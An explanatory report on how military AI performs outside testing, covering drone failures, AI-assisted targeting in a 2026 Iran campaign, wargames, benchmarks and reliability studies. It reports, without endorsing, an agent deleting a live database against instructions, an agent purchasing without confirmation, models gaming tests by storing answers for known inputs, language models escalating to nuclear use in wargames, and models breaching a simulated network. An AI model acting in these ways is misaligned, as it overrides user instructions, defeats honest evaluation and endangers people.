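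The causes of other failures are even less clear. Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that two Altius drones from the American company Anduril crashed during US Air Force tests in November 2025, one after nosediving 8,000 feet. Such crashes could come from the airframe, the engine, ordinary control software or a learned model. Ukrainian troops complained more specifically that Anduril's Ghost drone struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* also reports that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software went idle during a May 2025 exercise because they had not followed their instructions. Anduril has called such reports part of a wave of critical coverage, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X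 tests*.

Incident databases don't always show whether a failure came from a machine-learning model or from ordinary software. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) classifies a collision between drone boats and the capsizing of a support boat as AI incidents. Its short, AI-written summary attributes them to software glitches. But an ordinary programming mistake can also cause a collision, and more training data would not fix it.

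### A thousand targets in a day

The US campaign against Iran in 2026 used AI on a much larger scale. The military ran the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that now combines more than 179 data streams, and used Anthropic's language model, Claude, inside it. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states that the two helped generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

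There is good evidence that AI sped up this work. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign's command, said publicly that AI tools could cut processes from hours or days to seconds. In an earlier demonstration, 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Steckler cites an official at the agency that runs part of Maven, who said recognition software had raised capacity from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and Claude had raised it to 5,000.

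All of these figures come from people responsible for the system, and they measure speed, not the share of proposed targets that were correct. The pace of the strikes is weak evidence even of the system's speed, since it also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were ready and how long planners had been preparing. Manson makes this point in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), saying that the first day's thousand strikes need not have been the work of AI. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says only that AI "seemingly" enabled the rate of strikes. Steckler thinks the pace did not bring success in the war.

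Speed matters for accuracy because people are supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. If one analyst spent half an hour checking each target, 1,000 targets a day would keep about 63 analysts busy for an eight-hour shift, and 5,000 would need more than 300. With fewer analysts, they would have to check less. GZERO Media (2026), reporting Manson's findings, warns that the ability to verify targets is eroding. One officer in her book described approving the algorithm's conclusions with a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

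A deadly strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, next to a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Noema's commentary *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* reports that people blamed the strike on AI that used data from before the school opened a decade earlier. It adds that humans took part in the decision but nobody checked recent satellite images.

The school was struck, but AI's role in the strike has not been established. If the target came from a database entry older than the school, an officer using that entry without AI could have made the same mistake. If a model misclassified the school as a barracks in a current image, that would be a different error, and updating the database would not fix it. To attribute the strike to a model, investigators would need records of which system proposed the site, what data it used and what the people who approved the site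 saw. Haste could have contributed in either case, because a faster process leaves less time to discover that an entry is out of date.

### What secrecy hides

Military secrecy makes it very hard to estimate the size of the gap. Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, and its budget is classified. Manson told Hendrix that even the companies that supply its models can't see everything the military does with them on secret networks. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) also describes key details of AI's use in Iran as hidden from the public. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has not explained the projects' status.

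The table shows how little information accompanies the main accuracy figures.

| Case | Scores | Sample | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force missile detector | No score for familiar data; about 25% with a new sensor | Not published | A general warning about poor training data |
| Maven in a new region | 70% in Afghanistan; 30% in the Philippines | Not published | A journalist with access to insiders |
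| Maven against soldiers | Soldiers 84%; Maven about 60%, below 30% in snow | Not published | A journalist reporting on a unit that used Maven |
| Small attack drones in Ukraine | 10–20% by hand; 70–80% with AI guidance | Dozens of interviews, no count of flights | Soldiers and manufacturers who favour the technology |
| Helsing HX-2 | No public test score; 36% in Ukraine | 14 attacks | A document from a dissatisfied user |

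No row in the table gives both a test score and a combat score for the same version of a system, so we can't calculate the gap. The Air Force has also withheld the win-loss record of its AI-flown fighter. The evidence does show that recognition models can lose more than half their accuracy when the landscape or viewpoint changes, and that guidance over the last few hundred metres can make a drone several times as likely to hit. But these cases aren't a random sample, so we can't estimate from them how far a typical military system falls short in the field.

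Selective reporting could make hit rates look higher or lower than they are. If five companies each make a drone with a true hit rate of 50 per cent and test it in 14 attacks, the best of the five will score about 65 per cent on average, and the worst about 35, by luck alone. The company with the best score will advertise it, and someone may leak the worst score to a newspaper.

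## Can a system that wins strategy games plan or command in a war?

Recognising a tank and steering a drone into it are small parts of a battle. Someone also has to decide what the force should achieve, where each unit should go, and when to abandon the plan. Armies became interested in the programs that won at StarCraft II and Dota 2 because they made roughly these kinds of decisions.

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides command into defining the mission, managing operations and motivating people. A game's rules define the mission, and its units always obey, so a game-playing program only manages operations. Managing operations includes planning, which means working out courses of action for a commander to choose from.

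Sceptics argue that machine learning can't take over this work because it uses the wrong kind of reasoning, war lacks the data and agreed goals it needs, and any controller in a battle gets too little information.

### Guessing what is behind the hill

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, argue that machine learning will be of limited use in command, both tactical and strategic, however much data and computing power it has. They hold that command requires abduction and that machine learning can only do induction. Induction generalises from cases. If enemy radios fell silent before nine of the last ten attacks, an officer using induction will expect an attack when they fall silent again. Abduction infers a likely explanation from the facts at hand. If the radios are silent but supply trucks are driving away from the front, the officer may guess that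 the enemy is secretly pulling out. The Duke of Wellington called this "guessing what was at the other side of the hill".

Some abduction is just arithmetic. Suppose that the officer at first thinks an attack four times as likely as a withdrawal, and that trucks drive to the rear in 5 per cent of attacks and 60 per cent of withdrawals. The rule for weighing explanations is

P(explanation | clues) ∝ P(clues | explanation) × P(explanation)

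This gives 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for an attack and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for a withdrawal, so a withdrawal is now three times as likely. A computer can easily do this, and a poker program does something similar when it estimates which cards an opponent might hold. But the calculation can't produce an explanation that nobody has listed, such as that the enemy knows about the observers and is driving empty trucks back and forth. So Hunter and Bowen's argument is much more convincing for inventing explanations than for choosing between known ones.

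How a system learns doesn't determine how it can reason afterwards. Language models learn largely by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, which is a form of induction. Yet when a programmer gives one an error message, it often suggests a plausible cause, even for a fault in code that nobody else has seen. This looks much like abduction. The model's training text may include many similar faults, but an experienced engineer also draws on similar faults from the past. An army mainly needs to know how often the guesses are right, which tests can measure.

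Hunter and Bowen, in the notes to *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*, call undecidability the biggest hurdle they identify. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. They cite a proof that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* contains such problems, because players can arrange the cards so that predicting the winner is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. People still play *Magic* well without solving those cases. Similarly, a commander needs only a good decision in the battle at hand, not a method that works in every conceivable battle.

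In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) support the abduction argument by citing the historian Lawrence Freedman, who found no meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War. If the lack of a pattern ruled out machines, it would seem to rule out learning from experience too, yet Wilcox and Metcalf count experience among a commander's strengths.

Wilcox and Metcalf also report an exercise from July 2025, in which student strategists in the US Army had to recommend a response to a Chinese cyber-attack with help from Donovan, a military system running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The scenario didn't mention Taiwan, and the model's answers never mentioned it either. Wilcox and Metcalf regard this as a failure of abduction. But writers on Chinese strategy discuss Taiwan constantly, so raising it required no leap beyond precedent, and the students' papers also left it out. The exercise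 shows that an AI adviser may share its users' oversights, which is a serious fault. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o was already more than a year old at the time.

### Missing data and disputed goals

Goldfarb and Lindsay make a more modest claim, which has held up better. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment (deciding what each outcome is worth) and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, but someone still has to supply the data and the judgment. In a calculation of expected reward, prediction supplies the probabilities and judgment supplies the rewards. Lindsay's later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, illustrates this with a weather program. The program can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

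Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI's usefulness to vary with the task:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

StarCraft suits machine learning because it has a clear winner and a program can generate as many games as it needs. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed eight conditions that favour machine learning, and Lindsay finds that war fails nearly all of them. Its goals are ambiguous and change during the fighting, each war has many unique features, and commanders have to explain their decisions. War most easily meets the condition that errors be tolerable, because armies accept that some bombs will miss, though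 they accept far less error in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. Another condition is that the situation should not change quickly, so if AI speeds up war, it will make war less suitable for machine learning.

Lindsay finds the same difficulties in the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan from the 1980s to shoot down nuclear missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the plan, arguing that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions and that the enemy could change its weapons and decoys on the day of battle. Militaries usually make software reliable by repairing it in the field. Programmers had flown out to Navy ships by helicopter to make such repairs, but a missile war would last only 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for them. Parnas was writing about an older kind of AI, but these problems don't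 depend on how the software makes its decisions.

The shortage of data is now the weaker half of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument. Self-play can generate experience wherever a good simulator exists, and a language model already trained on a wide range of text needs few examples of a new task. Their point about judgment is harder to rebut, because an army can't determine from more data how many of its soldiers a bridge is worth. They also expect enemies to respond to good predictions by changing the problem. An opponent who can't beat an AI-planned tank attack may avoid tank battles and try to divide the attacker's allies instead.

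Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI will make people more important in war, but they don't claim that AI will be useless. The American campaign against Iran fits their table fairly well, because AI did intelligence and planning work while people remained responsible for approving targets.

### How much information does control require?

The mathematician Rodrick Wallace extends the data-rate theorem in his 2018 book, *Carl von Clausewitz, the Fog-of-War, and the AI Revolution: The Real World Is Not A Game Of Go*, and argues from the limits it places on control. The theorem gives the minimum flow of information that a controller needs to keep an unstable system under control.

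Suppose that a vehicle's deviation from its course doubles every second unless a controller corrects it, and that the controller knows the deviation only to within a range 8 metres wide. One second later, the range is 16 metres wide. One bit of information, a single yes or no, can identify which half of the range contains the true deviation. That brings the width back to 8 metres, and the controller can then make a correction based on the middle of that half. A deviation that doubles each second therefore needs at least one bit per second. In general, if deviations grow by a factor *a* each second and the controller receives R bits per second,

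next width = a × width / 2^R

The width stays bounded only if 2^R is at least *a*, or R ≥ log₂ a. R must be slightly higher if new random disturbances also arrive every second. When less information gets through, even the best controller cannot keep the width bounded. If jamming cut the flow in this example to one bit every two seconds, the width would double every two seconds, growing from 8 metres to about 8 kilometres after 20 seconds.

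The limit applies equally to human commanders, because the proof does not depend on whether the controller is a person or a program. Wallace (2022), in *How AI founders on adversarial landscapes of fog and friction*, concludes that no change to AI "or other cognitive systems" can make them immune to failure against a sophisticated enemy in the fog of war. Those other systems include people. The theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt promises of perfect control, but not a reason to prefer a human general to a program.

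Whether a program or a human commander does better depends on which can get and use more of the relevant information. A program can read far more reports than a headquarters staff can, though false reports from the enemy don't help either. Commanders can also reduce how much information they need. Keeping troops in reserve makes small setbacks grow more slowly. Letting a company commander respond to what they can see avoids sending that information up to headquarters and waiting for an order. Machines can also act on information where they gather it, as Ukraine's drones do when they track a target on board.

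The theorem is much harder to apply to a whole battle than to a vehicle, because engineers can measure how fast a vehicle leaves its course, but a battle has no single deviation to measure. Wallace's extension draws on physics, where a small change in temperature can suddenly turn water to ice. It predicts that a system short of information or resources may fail abruptly instead of getting gradually worse. This is a useful warning for test designers, but mathematics alone can't show how severe the shortage must be before a real headquarters fails.

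### What the game-playing programs did better

In *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, Scharre (2023) argues, by contrast, that machines could greatly outperform people at command and control. As evidence, he points to StarCraft II and Dota 2, where both sides have units with the same speed and abilities, so a program can win only by handling information, decisions and actions better.

Speed is only part of these programs' advantage over people. OpenAI Five played with a delay of 200 milliseconds, meant to match human reactions, but still excelled in team fights because its five characters struck at the same moment with exactly the force they needed. They also exchanged positions on the map more often than human teams do. AlphaStar moved units away after an attack instead of leaving them until the opponent attacked them. After playing it, the professional Grzegorz Komincz realised how much his own style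 relied on forcing opponents into mistakes. These programs also took risks more flexibly than people do. For example, the poker program Libratus sometimes bet twenty times the pot.

Scharre doesn't expect the programs themselves to work in combat and devotes much of the article to their weaknesses. When OpenAI let an audience choose a poor team of characters for its program, the program kept using familiar tactics that didn't suit those characters. Programs for both video games also relied heavily on winning small fights, perhaps at the expense of long-term planning.

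Game units also obey every order immediately and exactly. Much of a real commander's work is making sure that tired, frightened people have received an order, understood it and can carry it out. The advantages Scharre describes should therefore carry over better to forces made up mostly of machines, such as a group of drones with working radio links, than to an infantry brigade.

### StarCraft with army symbols

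The US Army Research Laboratory tried to bring these methods closer to war in its "artificial commander" project. *First-Year Report of ARL Director’s Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* (Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers rebuilt a training scenario called Tiger Claw inside StarCraft II. An American task force has to cross a desert riverbed, destroy the enemy force and seize an objective called Lion. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with military symbols and changed the units' speeds and weapon ranges. A StarCraft siege tank represented a tank company, and a marine represented infantry. The researchers estimated how much damage each unit could inflict and survive, aiming for a balanced fight.

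The program trained in 8,000 simulated battles against an opponent that followed hand-written rules. In 100 test battles, it scored slightly higher on average than a human player had in ten, and lost fewer units. Results were similar in OpSim, a military planning simulator, where the program's side lost about 0.5 units per battle, compared with about 4 for a commander that followed rules written by military experts. The program had learned sensible tactics that nobody had programmed, attacking with its tanks and fighting infantry and keeping vulnerable units out of the way.

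The scoring for the StarCraft version shows how hard it is to write down a commander's judgment. The program gained 10 points when a platoon crossed the riverbed and lost 10 if the platoon retreated. It gained 10 for destroying an enemy platoon and lost 10 when one of its own was destroyed. Seizing Lion, the purpose of the attack, earned nothing. Destroying four enemy platoons at the cost of three earned the same score as getting one platoon across without a fight. The researchers planned to add rewards based on the commander's intent. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models in military decisions, warns that rewarding casualties or captured ground may reproduce old mistakes from wars of attrition.

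Narayanan and colleagues chose machine learning because experts had to rewrite earlier planning software by hand whenever a new weapon or tactic appeared. A program that learns from simulated battles avoids some of that work, but someone still has to add each new weapon to the simulator and estimate what it can do. NATO's research organisation was also interested in this approach, and in 2021 it published a paper by Michael Rüegsegger and others on "self-optimizing" AI for tactical analysis and training.

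DARPA's SCEPTER programme tackled another difference between games and war. A military force has far too many options to list, whereas a chess player chooses from a short list of legal moves. Breaking Defense describes three attempts to narrow the options. Charles River Analytics combined machine learning with experts' rules of thumb. Parallax had experts draw flowcharts of plausible events, including one with almost a thousand events. BAE Systems used data from detailed military simulators to build simpler ones that run faster. The faster simulators make it practical to run millions of practice battles, but they add their own errors to those of the detailed simulators, and experts have to judge which details are safe to leave out. Human planners were also to judge the results, so the programme could show whether experts found the plans useful but not whether the plans would win.

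In a RAND Corporation report, *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (2024), Bunch, Hou and colleagues assessed reinforcement learning for operational command, the level at which a general directs a campaign. They found proposed solutions to many of the individual problems, but none that dealt with all of them together in a broad military application. Larger tasks need more data and simulation, and people are reluctant to trust a system whose work they can't evaluate. The report recommends starting with small problems. This is sound advice, but it leaves open how well a broad system would perform.

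### Battle plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has since compared AI and human planners in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, in 2025, planners had to match aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, or about 400 times as many plans per minute.

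Major General Robert Claude said some of the AI plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par" with people's. Both can be true if the human plans contained about as many errors. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools, and Henley reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent.

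Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people in the third experiment took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and evaluators considered 48 per cent of those plans viable and tactically valid. AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them scored 97 per cent. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning false statements that a language model presents as fact.

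Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) explains why the comparison favoured the AI tools. The organisers deliberately put the human participants under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and programs both received about 20 pages of instructions and data, which people forgot under pressure but the best programs did not. The company behind the winning tool had also reorganised every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. Goldfarb and Lindsay would count this as an example of people supplying the data that AI needs.

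The data included each weapon's probability of defeating a given target. In a war, these probabilities would be uncertain, and the enemy would be trying to change them. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so the organisers announced the weather's effects themselves. The 97 per cent figure is the best tool's score, and the Air Force has not published the scores of the others.

Even so, a lead of 49 percentage points is too large to dismiss. In war, tired officers also face unfamiliar problems and have too much to read, so some of the conditions that favoured the machines were realistic. The experiment is good evidence that AI can already draft plans faster than people and, in some circumstances, better. It is much weaker evidence that those plans would succeed, because evaluators judged them on paper and no enemy tried to defeat them.

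Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out. If a system got each step right 97 per cent of the time and nobody caught its mistakes, it would complete all 13 correctly about 67 per cent of the time (0.97^13 ≈ 0.67). Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

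As with the targets in Iran, speed makes it harder for people to catch mistakes. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. An officer who spent a minute checking each solution would need more than 100 hours to get through one tool's output. In another of Wilcox and Metcalf's exercises, a team adopted a plan from Donovan that looked sound but didn't account for limits on resources. The team discovered this half an hour into the game, yet one member still defended the plan because "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the mistake.

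In May 2026 the Air Force linked several tools: one identified possible targets, another matched weapons to them and a third drafted the plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain whose team used to take 50 minutes to an hour to complete one task and could now complete five or six in that time. The Air Force was still analysing the data. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund says the experiments are moving from simple scenarios to ambiguous ones with no perfect answer. The ambiguous scenarios will test judgment better but will be harder to score.

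### Language models at the wargame table

Unlike a paper evaluation, a wargame includes an opponent. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) reports how often an agent based on a language model beat demonstration opponents on a Chinese wargaming platform. Across 16 scenarios, its average win rate ranged from 5 to 65 per cent. The agent won about 63 per cent of games against the blue opponent but only about 19 per cent against the red one. In one scenario, it won every game against blue and none against red. This difference suggests that some scenarios favoured one side, so the win rates partly reflect the scenarios rather than the agent's skill. The results date from mid-2025, and newer models may do much better.

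Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play the leaders of opposing states in nuclear crises. On each turn, a model had to reflect on the situation, forecast what the other side would do and then act. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and that strategic nuclear threats occurred in 76 per cent. There were 21 games, so these percentages correspond to 20 and 16 of them.

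Panda and Reddie offer a plausible explanation. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so those doubts don't get into the training data. A model trained on the published material would therefore have learned from much more text about escalating a crisis than about ending one.

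They also object to treating such games as evidence about war. Analysts run wargames to learn how people decide under pressure, and a game between models only shows how models behave. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what human leaders would do. But anyone deciding whether to let a model advise a commander needs that information. For them, the results are a serious warning, although neither models nor human players face real consequences in a game.

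A wargame is a simulation, so a high score in one raises the same doubts as a high score in a flight simulator. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the US Air Force's studies and analysis division, said in November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate", even for the American side. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that Niewood hopes AI can help by imitating commanders and operators. The Air Force has asked companies for systems in which AI agents represent "every entity" in a game.

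Better imitations of enemy commanders could make wargames more demanding, but they would be hard to check. China has not recently fought a major war that American analysts could observe, so they have little to compare a simulated Chinese general with. Niewood plans to use the same AI tools for both sides but also warns that adversaries may think differently. If the same model plays both sides, the two sides may share blind spots, as KataGo's copies did in self-play.

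## Do general-purpose AI models escape the problem?

Developers first train the language models that play both sides in wargames, and that helped to rank targets for the strikes on Iran, on an enormous amount of human writing about almost everything. The leading models learn from pictures too, and practice in virtual environments comes later. OpenAI Five had no experience of anything outside Dota 2, whereas a language model's training text describes snow, decoys, ambushes and burnt-out tanks.

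This breadth should make distribution shift less common, because fewer situations are completely unlike the training data. The models can also reason in steps before answering, which lets them combine facts that never appeared together in training. If an officer tells a model that a bridge is down and the river has frozen, the model can suggest testing whether the ice will bear light vehicles, even if it was never trained on that map.

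Much of the later training looks more like a game, though. Developers use reinforcement learning on tasks that software can mark automatically, such as maths problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. These tasks have exact rules, unlimited retries and a clear score, and a model can exploit their faults just as a policy exploits a simulator's. If a programming task has ten tests, for example, a model can earn the full reward either by writing a program that solves the problem or by writing one that recognises the ten test inputs and returns stored answers.

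There are good arguments on both sides, and the best way to decide between them is to test models on tasks they have not practised.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of small visual games designed to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new objects and constraints.

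The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a person took when playing for the first time. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula for each completed level:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. A system that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. A score that low could mean a model understood almost nothing, or that it finished some levels by very inefficient trial and error.

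By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Because no game can score more than 100 per cent, a perfect total means the model finished every level and, on average, took roughly no more actions than a first-time human player.

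These scores are strong evidence against the idea that learned systems can do only what they have practised. ARC Prize publishes 25 of the games and holds back another 110 for evaluations and competitions, which makes memorising the answers much harder. Developers could still have trained their models on the public games or imitations of them, so some of the improvement since March may come from familiarity with this style of puzzle.

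The 30-point difference between the two setups matters to anyone buying such a system. The software around a model, called a harness, controls what information the model receives, which notes it keeps between steps, and how its answers become actions. *VISTA* (2026), for example, describes a harness for interactive visual worlds, which its designers ran with models from two companies. A score therefore measures the model and the harness together. The engineers who adapted the harness for GPT-6.2 Astra also knew what kind of test to prepare for, while an army may not know what its next battle will be like.

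The games still share several of the features that suit Go to machine learning. A wasted move only lowers the score, and nobody alters the game to mislead the player. Learning by experiment is much more dangerous in a minefield, where a wrong step can kill someone.

Some of the difficulty may also come from reading the grid rather than learning the rules. To find out how much, *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the public games in short strings of text, although some puzzles were too spatial to translate exactly. Other research suggests that perception is a weak point.

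### Right once or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four. Within a family, the names, order or layout change but the task stays the same. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

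The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. If a model got *c* of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. A single wrong answer reduces this from 1 to 5/15, or one third. To get the score for the family, the researchers multiplied the results for its four questions.

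The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but their strict scores averaged 86 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, at 92.4 per cent, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest of the five, at 80.5 per cent.

If every answer had an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row only about 61 per cent of the time (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61). The models did better than this because their errors were concentrated in a few questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

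Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer would remove many of the occasional errors, but not fix questions the model always gets wrong. A second model may not catch those errors either, because different models tended to fail on the same question. In one family of four question variants about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. A tester who used only those three would have concluded that most models could do the task.

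About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way something pointed. Extra reasoning did little to correct them. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its strict score rose by 42 points on maths and symbol tasks but by only 3 on vision. A model that miscounts the vehicles in a photograph can still reach a wrong answer even if its reasoning is sound.

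In another 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. For example, it might give the textbook solution to a well-known riddle even though the researchers had changed the crucial detail. Broad training data can cause this error because they contain the original riddle many times. A commander's problem may likewise resemble a famous battle but differ in one important respect.

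These results do not show that models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the models would probably do better on ordinary easy questions. Four people tried one question from each family and got 90.8 per cent right, less than the best models, even after the researchers had discarded every question that fewer than three of the four could answer. Nobody tested whether a person would give the same answer six times.

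In the full set of candidate questions, people were most accurate on pictures and least accurate on maths and logic, while the models showed the opposite pattern. A person with enough time to look at the picture should therefore be good at catching a model's most common kind of mistake.

### Agents at work

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, so its mistakes can do damage that a wrong quiz answer doesn't do by itself, such as deleting files or issuing refunds in error. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests included 165 general-assistant tasks, such as browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks for an airline. The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the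 format of the data, and made tools fail at random.

Most agents coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely. Yet agents that could complete a task often failed on some attempts. Overall reliability scores rose only a little over two years, and barely rose on the general-assistant tasks.

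This sounds worse than it is, because Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measure reliability separately from success. For each task, their score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If it improves from never completing a task to completing it four times in five, its score falls from 1 to 0.36. Most users would call it far more reliable, since they care about how likely it is to do what they need. The study also stops at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it does not cover the newer models that did well on ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's First Exam.

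Consistency still matters a lot when an agent works alone. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work before it takes effect. Without that check, every failure reaches the customer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that most of an agent's failures are benign, but some are catastrophic. An average success rate does not reflect this difference, since a misspelt name and a deleted database each count as one failure.

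Some systems have done much worse in real use than their developers' assessments suggested. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. These incidents show that serious failures happen outside the laboratory, but their frequency is unknown because nobody has counted the tasks that went well.

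Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. Other researchers found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the airline test's original 50 tasks. Once Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, accuracy rose significantly for all the models. Measured confidence also improved, because the wrong answer keys had made agents look overconfident when they were right.

### A network with nobody defending it

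In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had compromised a simulated company network in every completed run without human help. The network's designers had hardened it and had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Earlier that year, AISI had found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get all the way through an easier network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

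Simulation is less of a problem here than in air combat. A simulated network can run the same software as a real one, so a flaw that a model finds in the simulation is likely to exist in the real network. But the test had no active defenders. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, and their usual safeguards were off.

Defenders could change the result a lot. AISI had said that its earlier test networks lacked defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. In a well-defended company, an intruder who triggers an alarm may lose access within minutes, so a method that always works in the test but sets off alarms might rarely work outside it. The test therefore shows that the models can find and use weaknesses in a hardened network, but not how often they would get past people trying to stop them.

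An attacker also doesn't need much reliability. At $168 per attempt, succeeding only once in 20 attempts would cost about $3,400 per break-in, which would be cheap for a criminal. But a weapon that identified its target correctly only once in 20 attempts would be unusable.

### Reliable enough for a weapon?

In early 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, publicly disputed whether current models are reliable enough to control weapons. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms for defence users always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked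 to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

In February, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. He still thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department of War on making the systems more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

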